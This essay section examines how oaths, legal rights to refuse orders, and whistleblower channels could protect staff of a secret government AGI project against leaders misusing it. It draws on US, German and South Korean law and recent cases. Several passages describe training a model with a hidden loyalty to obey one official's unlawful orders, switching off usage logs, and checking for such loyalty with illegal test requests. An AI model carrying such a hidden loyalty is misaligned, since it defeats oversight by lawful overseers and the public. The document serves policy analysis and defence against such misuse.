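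These results don't transfer easily to defying a superior. Nobody in the tax game ordered the participants to lie, and honesty cost them only pennies. An engineer who refused an order would be risking a career and a clearance, and experiments on obedience suggest that direct orders are much harder to resist than small temptations. But people might take an oath more seriously when deciding whether to help someone seize power than when deciding whether to keep 17 pence from the Red Cross. No experiment has settled this, but a reasonable guess is that an oath would sway some people who were already close to refusing and have little effect on the rest.

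### A standard that colleagues share

An oath may do more when other people know about it. Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval (2023), in *Why do oaths work?*, tested this with a game about financial advice. An adviser saw three cards, each with an even chance of showing a star, and reported a number of stars to an investor. More stars meant a better chance of a return for the investor, but the adviser earned more if the investor put money in, whatever the cards showed. Without an oath, about 10% of advisers told the truth every time. The share was about 40% when advisers had to swear to be truthful but investors didn't know about the oath, and about 75% when investors did know.

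So roughly half of the improvement came from the advisers knowing that someone else would see them as oath-breakers. They had no choice about swearing, which suggests that a compulsory oath can still work. *Swearing to be a Good Banker* (Loonen and Rutgers, 2016) reports research in which voluntary promises had more effect, but adds that a forced promise made in public still creates expectations among the people who witness it. In an AGI project those witnesses would be colleagues, and the citizens the oath is supposed to protect would not see whether anyone kept it.

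The Dutch bankers' oath seems to have made it a little easier for colleagues to talk about ethical problems, which they have to do before they can act together. Merz, Willems and van Wingerde (2021), in *Tussen eed en tucht*, surveyed 243 bank employees for the Dutch banking association. Of these, 48.5% agreed that the oath had made ethical dilemmas easier to discuss, but almost 60% said they noticed little of the oath in their daily work. Among managers, 64% thought discussion had become easier, compared with 40% of other employees. The sample isn't representative because it came mostly from the association's own mailing list, and people on that list may be more interested in such matters than most bankers.

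The same survey asked what people would do if a colleague broke the oath. About 85% said they would confront the colleague and 56% would tell a manager, while fewer than 7% would go to the independent body that enforces the oath. When managers are misusing an AGI system, the project needs most staff to go to an independent body rather than confront the managers or report to them.

The closest real case to an AGI project is the joint resignation in February 2025 of 21 engineers, data scientists and product managers from Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, which had absorbed their office, the US Digital Service. In a joint letter quoted in an Associated Press report in Fortune, they recalled their oath to the Constitution and wrote that they could "no longer honor those commitments". They refused to use their skills to compromise government systems or endanger Americans' data.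 They made up about a third of the roughly 65 staff who remained after layoffs earlier that month. Only one of the 40 or so people laid off was an engineer, so the office's new leaders evidently wanted to keep technical staff.

This was a collective refusal, and the oath gave the group words that all of them had already said. The oath probably wasn't the main cause. They also objected to how their new colleagues had questioned them about political loyalty, and to what the layoffs would do to public services. More importantly, they left, and the work could continue without them. The Associated Press called the resignations a temporary setback for Musk. Once gone, they could no longer see what happened to the systems they were worried about, and their bosses had fewer people who might object. If a third of an AGI project's engineers resigned together, they might delay a training run, but they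 would also give the director a more compliant team.

### A reason to give the public

The letter did give the 21 a justification beyond their personal politics. A White House spokeswoman responded by dismissing the idea that protests and lawsuits would deter Trump. That isn't surprising, since this kind of justification has to persuade people other than the leader, such as judges, legislators, journalists and the colleagues who stayed.

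Invoking an oath may not persuade the public either. Kingsuwankul and colleagues found that investors judged advisers by experience. Investors who knew about the advisers' oath soon stopped trusting advisers who lied anyway, and investors who didn't know about it came to trust honest ones. In an online survey of 198 people in the Netherlands, almost half did not know that bankers swore an oath, or thought it unlikely. Someone who invokes an oath in public needs an audience that has heard of it and some evidence that they are keeping it.

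Secrecy makes both harder. The Digital Service staff could give their letter to a reporter, but an engineer who did the same with classified details could go to prison. The engineer's justification would have to persuade a small group of people with clearances. An oath has one advantage here, because members of Congress and inspectors general have sworn to support the same Constitution. An engineer who reports a plan to make a model obey the president unlawfully can appeal to a promise the listener has also made.

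German officers who resisted Hitler had to break their oath to him, and some West Germans still considered them traitors years later. In 1952 Otto Remer stood trial for defaming the men who plotted against Hitler in July 1944, and theologians testified that the oath had not forbidden resistance. Under the Weimar oath, which was to the constitution, the officers could have claimed to be keeping their word.

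### Who decides what the constitution requires?

An oath to a constitution does not specify who decides what the constitution requires, so both sides of a dispute can claim to be keeping their oath. On 6 January 2021, Vice President Mike Pence wrote that his oath prevented him from deciding alone which electoral votes to count. Members of the Oath Keepers, a militia that recruited soldiers and police officers, entered the Capitol the same day. The group took its name from the same promise to defend the Constitution and had published a list of ten orders that its members would refuse to obey. A jury later convicted the group's founder, Stewart Rhodes, of seditious conspiracy.

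The same could happen inside an AGI project. An engineer might cite the Constitution in refusing to give the president's office unrestricted access to a model. The director might reply that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, whom voters elected, and that the engineer is the one defying it. Both may be sincere. If staff disagree about what the oath requires, the oath could even make coordination harder, because each group would see the other as oath-breakers.

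An oath can be useful without settling hard cases. Courts settle those, and an official can promise to support the Constitution while accepting a court's reading of it. The oath matters most when an order is clearly unconstitutional but obeying is easier than refusing, as it would be if a president ordered staff to use a model to cancel an election. An oath to a leader settles who decides, but it is worse because it gives that power to the person staff may need to resist. If an oath to the constitution leaves staff uncertain, some will hesitate and ask questions, which is a problem for anyone who needs many people to act quickly.

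This reply depends on the courts. They may take months, they may never hear about a secret project, and a leader who is ready to seize power may ignore them. The director can also ask government lawyers for an opinion that an order is lawful, and few engineers would feel qualified to disagree. An oath can reduce the problem by naming particular acts, which leaves less to interpret. But the Oath Keepers also had such a list, so a list is only useful if it is narrow and acceptable to people who disagree about politics.

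### An oath for project staff

A draft for an American project might read as follows.

> I swear or affirm that my first loyalty in this work is to the Constitution of the United States, and not to any leader, party or company. I will not knowingly build, train or operate an AI system to help anyone gain or keep power unlawfully. I will not knowingly give a system a hidden loyalty, or train it to obey unlawful orders. I will not deceive the project's lawful overseers about what a system can do, whom it obeys or who is using it. If anyone orders me to do these things, I will refuse, and I will report the order to someone whom the law allows to hear it. I will keep the project's secrets, but I will not treat secrecy as a reason to stay silent before that person. Where a court has decided what the Constitution requires, I will follow the court and not my superiors. I make this promise whether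 I work for the government or for a company.

Everyone on the project would swear the oath, including contractors, and the leaders would go first, in front of their staff. Reminders and recent promises seem to work better than old promises, so staff could repeat the second paragraph before each major training run, perhaps by typing it out. In the tax game, typing out the most effective oath raised reported income by 12.6 percentage points, compared with 5.0 for ticking a box, although typing made little difference across the oaths as a whole. Congress should set the wording by statute and forbid the project from asking for any other pledge of loyalty, because Blomberg replaced one oath with another in a single day.

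Suppose the director asks a contractor's engineer to train the next model to obey the head of state even when the orders are illegal. The oath clearly forbids this, and both the engineer and the colleagues who heard the director swear the same oath can see that without a theory of executive power. The oath also makes clear to contractors that constitutional duties aren't only for officials.

The oath wouldn't settle whether an order is unlawful when government lawyers say emergency powers permit it and no court has ruled. It also wouldn't cover misuse that the law allows, such as the kinds of surveillance that worried Anthropic in its dispute with the Department of War. An engineer who writes training examples without knowing which model they are for wouldn't break the oath, because it covers only what people do knowingly. And a leader who plans to seize power can swear it insincerely.

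Dutch experience with a bankers' oath suggests caution about adding penalties to strengthen the constitutional oath. A disciplinary body can fine bankers who break the code behind their oath, or ban them from the industry for up to three years. According to Merz and colleagues, it imposed a sanction in 43% of the completed cases about staff in advice and operations, but in only 3% of those about directors and policymakers. Some of this gap may be because complaints against senior people were weaker. However, according to a question put in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the disciplinary body itself regretted being unable to judge whether the former leaders of the bank ING had broken the oath. Bank staff also said that customers sometimes threatened them with complaints to get their way. A project director could similarly accuse an engineer who refused an order of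 breaking the oath, so it would be safer to leave punishment to the ordinary courts.

The oath also gives staff a duty to refuse but no right to do so. The project could still dismiss an engineer who kept the oath, unless a statute forbade it.

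## When may staff refuse an order?

Under 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(9)(D), a provision of the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, managers may not punish most American federal civil servants for refusing an order that "would require the individual to violate a law". Until then, staff were expected to "comply, then grieve", meaning that they carried out the order and challenged it afterwards. Many managers wanted to keep that rule. At a 1987 House hearing, described in the Federal Circuit's *Rainey v. Merit Sys. Protection Bd* (2016), the leading case on the provision, the head of the Senior Executives Association argued that employees should obey first unless lives were at stake. Congress gave staff the right to refuse anyway, but worded it cautiously.

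### Civil servants

Timothy Rainey, a State Department official, oversaw a contract for a military training programme in Africa. In 2013 his supervisor told him to make the contractor rehire a subcontractor it had dropped. Rainey refused because he thought this would breach federal procurement rules, and the supervisor took the contract away from him. The Federal Circuit held that the right to refuse an order that would violate "a law" covered only statutes. The procurement rules were a regulation, so Rainey had no protection even if the order did breach them, which the court never decided. The judges acknowledged good policy reasons for a wider right but said that only Congress could provide one.

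Congress did so about a year later. The Follow the Rules Act added the words "rule, or regulation" after "law". President Trump signed it on 14 June 2017, according to The American Presidency Project's *President Donald J. Trump Signs H.R. 657 into Law* (2017). Employees don't need to show that the order was criminal, as FedSmith's *Follow the Rules Act broadens whistleblower protections* (2017) explains, but they still have to carry out reasonable orders that break no rule. A 2012 reform had already let them appeal against smaller punishments for refusing, such as a reprimand or a short suspension, according to Federal Times' *Do you have to obey now grieve later* (2019).

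This is the strongest refusal right that any group of American project staff would have, but it would still have several weaknesses in a state AGI project. One comes from the 2017 reform. A supporter of the bill argued in the Congressional Record (2017) that an agency's rules are in many ways the standing orders of its head. That is a good reason to protect an employee whose immediate boss ignores the rules, but the protection is weaker against the head of the agency, who can often rewrite an internal rule before giving the order.

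Employees also can't be sure of protection if they refuse an order that they honestly but mistakenly think would break a rule. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' report on the Senate version of the bill, *Follow the Rules Act* (2017), said the right should cover orders an employee "reasonably believes" would break a rule. But the provision doesn't mention belief. The neighbouring provision on disclosures does, so an engineer has more room for error when reporting a suspicious order than when refusing it.

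The Federal Circuit's narrow reading of "a law" also leaves it unclear whether staff may refuse an order that violates only the Constitution. Most unconstitutional orders probably break a statute or regulation too. It would still be odd if engineers swore an oath to the Constitution but had no clear right to refuse an order because it was unconstitutional.

The right's most serious weakness is that the president can take it away. The statute doesn't cover policy-making positions, and it lets the president exclude other positions if "conditions of good administration" make it necessary. A president who expected resistance could exclude the project's staff before giving any unlawful orders.

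### Military personnel

Soldiers have a duty to refuse some orders, but little protection if they misjudge which ones. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, the rulebook for American military trials, courts infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and subordinates disobey it at their own risk. The inference doesn't apply to a patently illegal order, such as an order to commit a crime. This is much the same as a manifestly unlawful order, which any ordinary person who received it would recognise as illegal. Soldiers who obey such an order can't use it as a defence. William Calley tried this defence after the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, but the military's highest court upheld his murder convictions in 1973.

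A soldier who refuses an order that is neither patently illegal nor clearly lawful takes a legal risk. If the order turns out to be unlawful, the soldier has committed no offence, but may only find this out at a court martial. In 1995 Michael New, an army medic, refused to wear United Nations insignia for a deployment to Macedonia because he believed the order was illegal. The military judge ruled that the order was lawful and did not let the jury consider the question. New received a bad-conduct discharge and lost his appeal to the military's highest court in 2001. Other refusers could be punished more severely, because wilfully disobeying a superior officer can lead to years in prison.

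A cyber officer on an AGI project would therefore have good reason to refuse an order only when it was obviously illegal. That standard suits an army in battle, where hesitation can kill people, but it is much less suitable for software work, because an order about training data or access settings rarely looks like a crime to the person who receives it.

### Contractors and intelligence staff

Under 10 CFR Part 708, an Energy Department regulation, staff of the contractors that run the department's laboratories may refuse to take part in something only if it would violate a federal health or safety law or gives them a reasonable fear of serious injury to themselves, other employees or the public. They must first have asked their employer to fix the problem and been turned down. Within 30 days of refusing, they must also report the problem to the employer or to an official who can deal with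 it.

These rules make sense for laboratories that handle plutonium. An engineer could perhaps use them to refuse to remove the safeguards meant to stop a model from helping to make a pathogen, since the public might well be injured. But if the director wanted to use the model to blackmail a senator, nobody would have reason to fear an injury, so Part 708 would give the engineer no right to refuse.

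Most other federal contractors' staff have even less protection. The main statutes that cover them were written to protect people who report wrongdoing, not people who refuse to take part in it. Senator Gary Peters introduced a bill in 2025 that would extend the protection to refusals. State law can fill some of the gap, since courts in many states, including California, let employees sue if a company fires them for refusing to commit a crime. But an engineer on a secret project might need classified evidence to prove this, and the government can ask a court to exclude such evidence or dismiss the case.

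Congress left the CIA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and several other agencies out of the civil servants' statute. Separate laws protect their staff for reporting wrongdoing through approved channels, but don't expressly protect them for refusing an order. If an analyst refused an order and reported it to an inspector general, the agency could not lawfully punish the report, but it could say it was punishing the refusal.

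### Germany's two rules

German law gives soldiers broader rights to refuse orders than it gives civil servants, the reverse of the American arrangement. Under section 11 of the Soldiers' Act, soldiers must not obey an order if doing so would be a crime. They may also ignore an order that violates human dignity or serves no official purpose. Soldiers who mistake an order for either of these last two kinds are excused only if they could not have avoided the mistake and could not reasonably have been expected to use a legal remedy instead.

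The official-purpose test would be valuable in an AGI project because misuse often means using public resources for private ends, and a soldier could refuse such an order without finding a specific law that it breaks. But a leader who gives an order to stay in power will rarely admit it. The leader may describe spying on an opponent as counter-intelligence, or justify making a model personally loyal as a security measure.

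In 2003 a German major, Florian Pfaff, refused to keep working on a military software project because his superiors could not rule out that it would support the invasion of Iraq, which he considered illegal. A military court demoted him, but in 2005 the Federal Administrative Court cleared him, relying on the constitutional right to freedom of conscience. Pfaff did not have to prove that the software was unlawful. An engineer who builds a general-purpose AI system is in a similar position, since the harm depends on what someone else later does with it.

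A German civil servant who doubts that an order is lawful must tell their superior and, if the superior insists, raise the objection with the next superior up. If that person confirms the order, the official must carry it out but is no longer personally responsible for it. The official can demand the confirmation in writing. The duty to obey ends only if the act would violate human dignity or would recognisably be a crime or a regulatory offence.

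This procedure forces two superiors to take responsibility for a doubtful order, and it leaves a record. It would probably stop a reckless middle manager, but it would be much weaker against a project's director, who could sign the confirmation, or whose own superior might have wanted the order carried out.

### Three orders

Suppose an engineer on an American project receives three orders. The first is to use the project's model to break into a legislator's email without a warrant. The second is to switch off the logs that record who uses the model and for what. The third is to train the next model to obey one named official.

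The order to break into a legislator's email account is plainly unlawful, because it violates statutes on computer crime and private communications. A director could still try to make it look lawful, since the main computer crime statute exempts lawfully authorised intelligence work. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that five agency employees had improperly accessed the files of Senate staff who were investigating the CIA's interrogation programme. A review panel later recommended that the agency punish none of them. That case was less clear than a break-in to a legislator's own account would be, because the files were on a network that the CIA had provided.

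It is much harder to say what law the logging order breaks. Federal law restricts the destruction of government records, but an engineer who switches off a log only prevents new records from being created. The general duty to document an agency's important decisions falls on the head of the agency, and it doesn't clearly extend to every query typed into a model. If an internal project rule required the logs, a civil servant could refuse the order, but only until the director changed the rule. The director could also give an innocent reason for the order, such as protecting the names of secret agents that appear in the queries.

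The training order may not break any law. Armies routinely build systems that obey a particular commander, and no federal statute clearly forbids an agency from training a model this way. Helping would be a crime if the engineer knew that the official planned a coup, but the engineer probably wouldn't know, and the official might not have decided yet.

| Worker | Break into the email | Switch off the logs | Train the loyal model |
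|---|---|---|---|
| US civil servant | Can refuse | Can refuse only if a law or rule requires the logs | Probably no right |
| US soldier | Must refuse | Refuses at own risk | Refuses at own risk |
| Energy Department contractor's employee | Not under Part 708, but state law may help | Only if a safety law requires the logs or someone could get hurt | Only with a reasonable fear of serious injury |
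| Other contractor's employee | State law may help | Probably no right | Probably no right |
| US intelligence employee | No express protection, though obeying may be a crime | No express protection | No express protection |
| German soldier | Must refuse | Can refuse if it serves no official purpose | Can refuse if it serves no official purpose |
| German civil servant | Must refuse | Must object, then obey if superiors confirm | Must object, then obey if superiors confirm |

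Of the three orders, the law is clearest about the break-in, which is the least dangerous. A break-in harms one legislator and may leave traces that an investigator can find. Without logs, nobody could trace any later break-in. Training the loyal model is more dangerous still, because the official could then ask the model to break into the email, and no engineer would receive an order that they could refuse. The right to refuse is weakest for the training run, although that may be the last point at which a human refusal matters.

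### South Korea's soldiers

South Korea shows how people behave when a leader gives them orders like these. At 22:27 on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television and accused the opposition of working with North Korean communists. The martial law order banned political activity, including meetings of the National Assembly. The Assembly could end martial law by a majority vote, so Yoon needed to keep its members from voting. The army sent special forces and troops from the capital's defence command to the Assembly building.

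Prosecutors said Yoon told two lieutenant generals, Kwak Jong-geun of the special forces and Lee Jin-woo of the capital's defence command, to break through the doors of the chamber and drag the legislators out. They said he told Lee to do it "even if it means shooting". Kwak later testified that he had thought the order was unlawful and had not passed it on to his troops. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, one of Lee's officers, testified that Lee had ordered him to send men into the building to pull legislators out. Cho told approaching reinforcements not to cross a bridge over the Han river.

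By about 1 a.m., 190 legislators had reached the chamber, and they voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon lifted it at 4:30 a.m. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, it partly credited the quick vote to soldiers and police carrying out their orders half-heartedly.

Few of these soldiers openly refused. They delayed, left orders out or stopped on the way. This was sensible, because an open refusal might have led Yoon to replace them while there was still time. The soldiers had some legal support, since South Korean courts had long held that a subordinate has no duty to obey a manifestly unlawful order. The orders were also easy to judge, because everyone in the country could watch soldiers trying to get into the parliament, and officers could see what was wrong without legal advice. An engineer who receives the logging order has none of this context.

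Kwak had sent his troops to the Assembly, though he didn't order them to drag anyone out. Prosecutors had him arrested within two weeks, and at his trial in March 2025 he admitted all the charges. The army removed him in December 2025 but let him keep his full pension because he had cooperated with investigators. The government honoured Cho and several other soldiers for resisting unlawful orders. In 2026 courts sentenced Yoon to life in prison for insurrection and General Park An-su, his martial law commander, to ten years. Korean officers now know that obeying such orders can be more dangerous than refusing them, at least if the attempt fails.

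In November 2025 the new government also proposed replacing the statutory "duty of obedience", which had applied to South Korean civil servants since 1949, with a duty to follow a superior's direction and supervision. Under the proposal, officials could state objections and refuse an instruction they judged unlawful, and their superiors could not penalise them for it. Defence officials and legislators worked on a similar change for soldiers, whose service law also requires obedience.

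The proposal for civil servants goes further than American law, because it starts from the official's own judgement of whether an order is lawful. This would help an engineer who can't prove that an order is illegal, but also an official who dislikes a policy and can think of a legal argument against it. The right would still cover only unlawful instructions, so staff couldn't use it to refuse to build the loyal model unless South Korea also outlawed building one.

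### A dispute over saying it aloud

In November 2025, Senators Mark Kelly and Elissa Slotkin and four members of the House, all Democrats who had served in the military or in intelligence, released a video telling US soldiers and intelligence staff that "you can refuse illegal orders", and that they must. The six were describing existing law, but Trump called this "seditious behavior, punishable by death".

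In January 2026 Hegseth, the secretary of war, sent Kelly a letter of censure and began proceedings that could lower his retired rank, and his pension with it. Kelly was the only one of the six who had served long enough to retire from the military with a pension (ABC News, 2026), so he was the only one Hegseth could punish this way. According to The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Mark Kelly v. Pete Hegseth* (2026), Hegseth objected in the letter to the video and to Kelly's criticism of troop deployments in American cities and of strikes on boats that allegedly carried drugs, and he raised the possibility of criminal prosecution if Kelly continued.

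Kelly sued. On 10 February a grand jury declined to indict the six legislators, and two days later Judge Richard Leon blocked the Pentagon from punishing Kelly. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Kelly v. Hegseth* (2026), Leon wrote that Hegseth had relied on the principle that members of the armed forces have weaker free speech rights because the military depends on obedience. Leon would not extend that principle to a retired officer who sits in Congress. The government gave notice of appeal on 24 February, according to OPB's *Pentagon appeals order blocking Sen. Mark Kelly’s punishment* (2026).

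The appeals court heard the case on 7 May. It seemed inclined to side with Kelly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight*. Judge Cornelia Pillard pointed out that nobody in the video had told troops to disobey lawful orders, according to NTD's *Appeals Court Appears Likely to Reject Hegseth’s Claim Against Sen. Kelly*. The government's lawyer replied that the video had to be considered alongside Kelly's other statements, and that the judges should defer to Hegseth's view that Kelly meant to undermine obedience.

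This case shows how a government may treat people who talk about the right to refuse orders, but it did not test that right because nobody had refused one. Kelly was able to fight because he had a Senate seat, a national audience and good lawyers. Leon's reasoning would not protect an officer on active duty who told colleagues the same thing in a project's canteen. Refusals achieve more when several people make them, as in South Korea, and staff can hardly agree on what to refuse if they are afraid to discuss it.

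The video also told CIA employees that they could refuse illegal orders. This is true in the sense that they have no duty to commit crimes, but no statute expressly protects them from the consequences of refusing, and staff would need to understand the difference. Haley Fuller, who covered the video for Military.com, criticised it for giving no example of an order that troops should refuse. The video therefore didn't show soldiers how to recognise an illegal order.

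### Could staff block an elected government?

One objection to any refusal right is that unelected staff could use it to veto an elected government's policies. Even if their legal argument failed, a delay of some months might be enough to block a policy.

Defenders of a right to refuse unlawful orders usually reply that it would not let staff block lawful policies. The limit also has democratic authority, because an elected legislature passed the laws that the engineers would be following. Congress seems not to have expected much obstruction when it widened the civil servants' right in 2017. According to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, the Congressional Budget Office thought even a 20% rise in whistleblower cases was unlikely.

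This reply is convincing when the law is settled, but people often disagree about what the law is. In September 2025 the Trump administration began the boat strikes that Kelly criticised. Government lawyers concluded that the strikes were lawful, but many outside experts on the law of war disagreed. An officer who refused to take part would have been acting on one respectable view of the law against another. Deciding whether that officer was blocking a policy or an illegal act would require first settling whether the strikes were lawful.

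Secrecy makes disputes like this last longer. From 2006 the National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, with the approval of judges on a secret court. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the statute behind the programme did not authorise it. An analyst who refused to work on the programme in 2010 would have been right about the law, but would have waited five years for that ruling while the agency, its lawyers and the only judges who knew about the programme disagreed.

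How well the reply works therefore depends on what happens while the law is in doubt. If the right covers only orders that a court later finds unlawful, few people will risk using it. If it covers any order an employee reasonably believes is unlawful, staff can slow down contested policies as well as illegal ones.

The second result would rarely amount to a veto, though, because the director can usually give the task to someone else unless many staff refuse together. If many staff refuse even though they would lose good careers by being wrong, that is some evidence that the order is bad, although it could also mean that they share the same politics. A mistaken refusal also tends to do less lasting harm than mistaken obedience, because a lawful project can usually recover from a week's delay, while a country may not recover from a model that helps one official take power.

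### A law that names the acts

Congress could avoid much of this uncertainty by making the dangerous acts unlawful in advance. Forethought has proposed two rules that would do some of this. One would require agencies to log their use of AI and would make the logs federal records, so an order to switch off the logs would break a statute and a civil servant could refuse it under existing law. The other would require agencies to use AI systems that follow the law rather than just their instructions. Forethought acknowledges that the second rule leaves hard questions open, including which laws a model should follow and how it should judge whether an action would break them.

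A ban on loyal models should not cover every model that obeys one official, because that would include ordinary military software. It would be better to forbid training a model to carry out a person's unlawful orders or to hide whom it obeys. Engineers could then check a training order by giving the model a set of clearly illegal requests in the official's name and seeing whether it complies.

The statute would also need to give the same refusal right to civil servants, soldiers, intelligence staff and contractors' employees, and to stop the president from excluding any of them. It should protect refusals based on a reasonable belief, so that staff don't lose their careers over an honest mistake.

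For most disputed orders, Congress could borrow the German civil servants' rule. The engineer would object, a superior would confirm the order in writing, and the engineer would then have to obey unless the act was recognisably a crime. This would leave decisions on contested policy to the elected government. If an engineer reasonably believed that an order required one of the listed acts, however, everyone would have to stop work on that task until a reviewer outside the project had ruled on it, perhaps within three days. Otherwise the director could immediately give the task to a more compliant colleague. If the reviewer allowed the work to go ahead, the project would have to tell whoever took it over that someone had refused it, and why.

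Leaders would have reasonable objections. Three days is a long time during a cyberattack, so the reviewer would need to be able to rule within hours in an emergency. A president might also argue that Congress cannot restrict how a commander-in-chief uses military AI, and courts could take years to settle the question. The law would still depend on engineers knowing enough about their work to recognise a listed act when someone orders it.

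The engineer would have to tell the reviewer about the refusal, and the explanation would almost certainly contain classified information. Giving it to the wrong person could be a crime.

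## Whom can staff lawfully tell about misuse in a secret project?

Suppose an engineer on a secret AGI project finds logs showing that the president's aides have used its model to collect damaging information on senators. Giving the logs to the right inspector general would be a protected disclosure, but giving them to a journalist could lead to ten years in prison under the Espionage Act, even if every entry is genuine and the aides broke the law. Showing them to one of the senators might be lawful or a crime, depending on who employs the engineer, which agency classified the logs and which committees the senator sits on.

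The essential difference between intelligence whistleblowers and others is the need to protect classified information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (2018). A nurse whose manager ignores a complaint can go to a regulator and then perhaps to a newspaper. Staff on a secret project can lawfully report misuse to only a few recipients, and if all of them are loyal to the project's leader or afraid to act, there is no one else the staff can lawfully tell.

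Staff may not lawfully be able to tell even their colleagues, since two engineers in different compartments who suspect the same misuse can't lawfully compare what they know. An inspector general could interview both.

### The recipients open to each worker

All staff may report misuse to an inspector general or to a supervisor who is cleared for the material. A dissent channel would add another recipient inside the project. The rules for different groups of staff differ mainly on disclosure to Congress.

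The Whistleblower Protection Act lets most civil servants take classified information to an inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, an agency that protects federal whistleblowers. They may also take it to Congress, but only if an agency outside the intelligence community classified it and it reveals no intelligence sources or methods. Like the right to refuse, these rights don't extend to staff at agencies the act excludes, such as the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI. The president can also exclude any unit whose main function is foreign intelligence or counter-intelligence, and might describe an AGI project that way, especially if it spent much of its time tracking Chinese AI.

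The main whistleblower law for contractors' staff protects reports to members of Congress, among others. It doesn't cover staff of intelligence agencies' contractors who report on those agencies' activities, so an engineer could lose this protection because the NSA signed the contract instead of the Energy Department.

The most generous rule applies to the Energy Department's defence work. Under 42 U.S.C. 7239, which dates from 1999, employees of the department and its contractors may take classified evidence of lawbreaking to members of the congressional committees that oversee the work, those committees' cleared staff, the department's inspector general or the FBI. They must follow guidance on protecting the information, but they don't have to go to the inspector general first. The law would be a good model for an AGI project, but it is unclear whether it would already cover one, because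 it applies only to people engaged in the department's "defense activities".

| Worker | Inspector general | Intelligence committees | Other members of Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil servant outside intelligence | Yes | Yes, if a non-intelligence agency classified the information and it reveals no sources or methods | On the same conditions |
| Soldier | Yes | Protected if lawful, but no clear permission to share classified details | Same as for the committees |
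| Intelligence employee, or employee of an intelligence contractor | Yes | Generally only through the 1998 procedure described below | Generally no, though FBI staff may take unclassified concerns to any member |
| Energy Department defence worker, including contractors' staff | Yes | Yes, if the committee oversees the work | Only members of other committees that oversee the work |
| Other contractor's employee | Yes | Protected, but no clear permission to share classified details | Same as for the committees |

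The FBI exception can matter. In October 2026 Jill Fields, a former FBI analyst, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that senior officials had ordered investigations of people in Los Angeles solely because they had protested against immigration enforcement. The Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Jill Fields* (2026) states that Fields first raised the matter inside the bureau and suffered reprisals. An NSA analyst with a similar allegation about a classified programme couldn't simply have written to the same senators.

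Presidents have also disputed how far Congress can open these routes. When Bill Clinton signed the 1998 law on intelligence whistleblowers, he stated that it did not limit his constitutional authority to control what classified information reached Congress. Congress argues that it can't oversee agencies if the president decides what it may hear about them. Courts have never fully settled the question, so a president who wanted to silence an AGI project's staff could claim the same authority as Clinton, even against a well-drafted statute.

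### The 1998 procedure

That law is the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act, whose procedure now appears in several similarly worded statutes. The most relevant one here covers complaints to the inspector general of the intelligence community, who oversees programmes under the Director of National Intelligence (DNI). PolicyRisk's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* reproduces that statute's text as of April 2026. NSA staff can instead complain to the Defense Department's inspector general, and FBI staff to the Justice Department's, as PolicyRisk's *Additional Provisions with Respect to Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community* sets out.

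The employee's complaint must be about an urgent concern, which can take three forms. The first is a "serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or Executive order, or deficiency" in the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity. This must be a matter of national security, not a difference of opinion about public policy. The second is a false statement to Congress about an intelligence activity, or a deliberate withholding of important facts about one. The third is retaliation against someone who reported an urgent concern.

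The employee submits the complaint in writing, or the inspector general writes down a spoken one. The inspector general has 14 calendar days to decide whether it appears credible. Until December 2024, this period began when the complaint arrived. It now begins when the employee confirms that they intend to tell Congress, so an employee who doesn't know to confirm this may wait indefinitely. The DNI's office (ODNI) still describes the old rule on its website.

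The inspector general sends the complaint and the finding to the DNI, who has seven calendar days to forward them to the House and Senate intelligence committees, with any comments. If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, or passes on an inaccurate version, the employee may contact the committees directly. Before doing so, the employee must notify the DNI through the inspector general, then obtain and follow the DNI's instructions for contacting them securely.

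An engineer's report could reach Congress in three weeks if everything went well. The table shows the report's path through a project inside an intelligence agency and where it could stall.

| Step | Time limit | How an official could stop or delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer collects evidence and writes the complaint | None | Managers could move the evidence to a compartment the engineer can't enter |
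| Inspector general decides whether it is an urgent concern | None stated separately | An inspector general loyal to the leader could call it a policy dispute |
| Inspector general decides whether it is credible | 14 days | The agency could hold back records, or the DNI could halt an investigation to protect "vital national security interests" |
| DNI forwards the complaint | 7 days | The DNI could refuse |
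| Engineer asks to contact the committees directly | None | The DNI could give no instructions |
| Committees investigate | None | The White House could withhold documents |

The engineer can't ask a judge to enforce any of these deadlines, because the statute bars courts from reviewing what the DNI or the inspector general does at these steps. The direct route is open to employees whose complaints the inspector general doesn't find credible, but not expressly to those whose credible complaints the DNI refuses to forward. The engineer can therefore have fewer options if the inspector general finds the complaint credible.

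Some parts of the statute do help. If the DNI halts an investigation, they must explain why to the committees within seven days, which would at least tell Congress where to look. Inspectors general can't subpoena intelligence agencies, but agencies can't refuse them records merely because of their classification level. Anyone who has filed a complaint may tell a member of either committee that it exists and when they filed it. This is a small right, but the DNI has no power to delay it, and it gives the committees something to ask about.

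### The call with Ukraine's president

In a phone call on 25 July 2019, President Trump asked Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, to investigate Joe Biden, a likely opponent in the next election, and Biden's son. An intelligence employee filed a complaint about the call on 12 August. The complaint also alleged that White House officials had moved the record of the call to a computer system meant for especially sensitive secrets. Michael Atkinson, the inspector general, found the complaint urgent and credible, and sent it to the acting director of national intelligence, Joseph Maguire, on 26 August.

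Maguire had until 2 September to forward the complaint. He consulted the Justice Department instead, which advised him on 3 September that he didn't have to forward it. The department's *"Urgent Concern" Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) argued that a president's remarks to a foreign leader did not relate to the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity under the DNI's authority. More than sixty inspectors general later protested that the opinion would deter whistleblowers.

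Atkinson told the committees on 9 September that a complaint existed, but not what it contained. The chairman of the House committee subpoenaed it, newspapers began to uncover the story, and the House opened an impeachment inquiry on 24 September. The committees received the complaint the next day. The House impeached Trump in December, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020.

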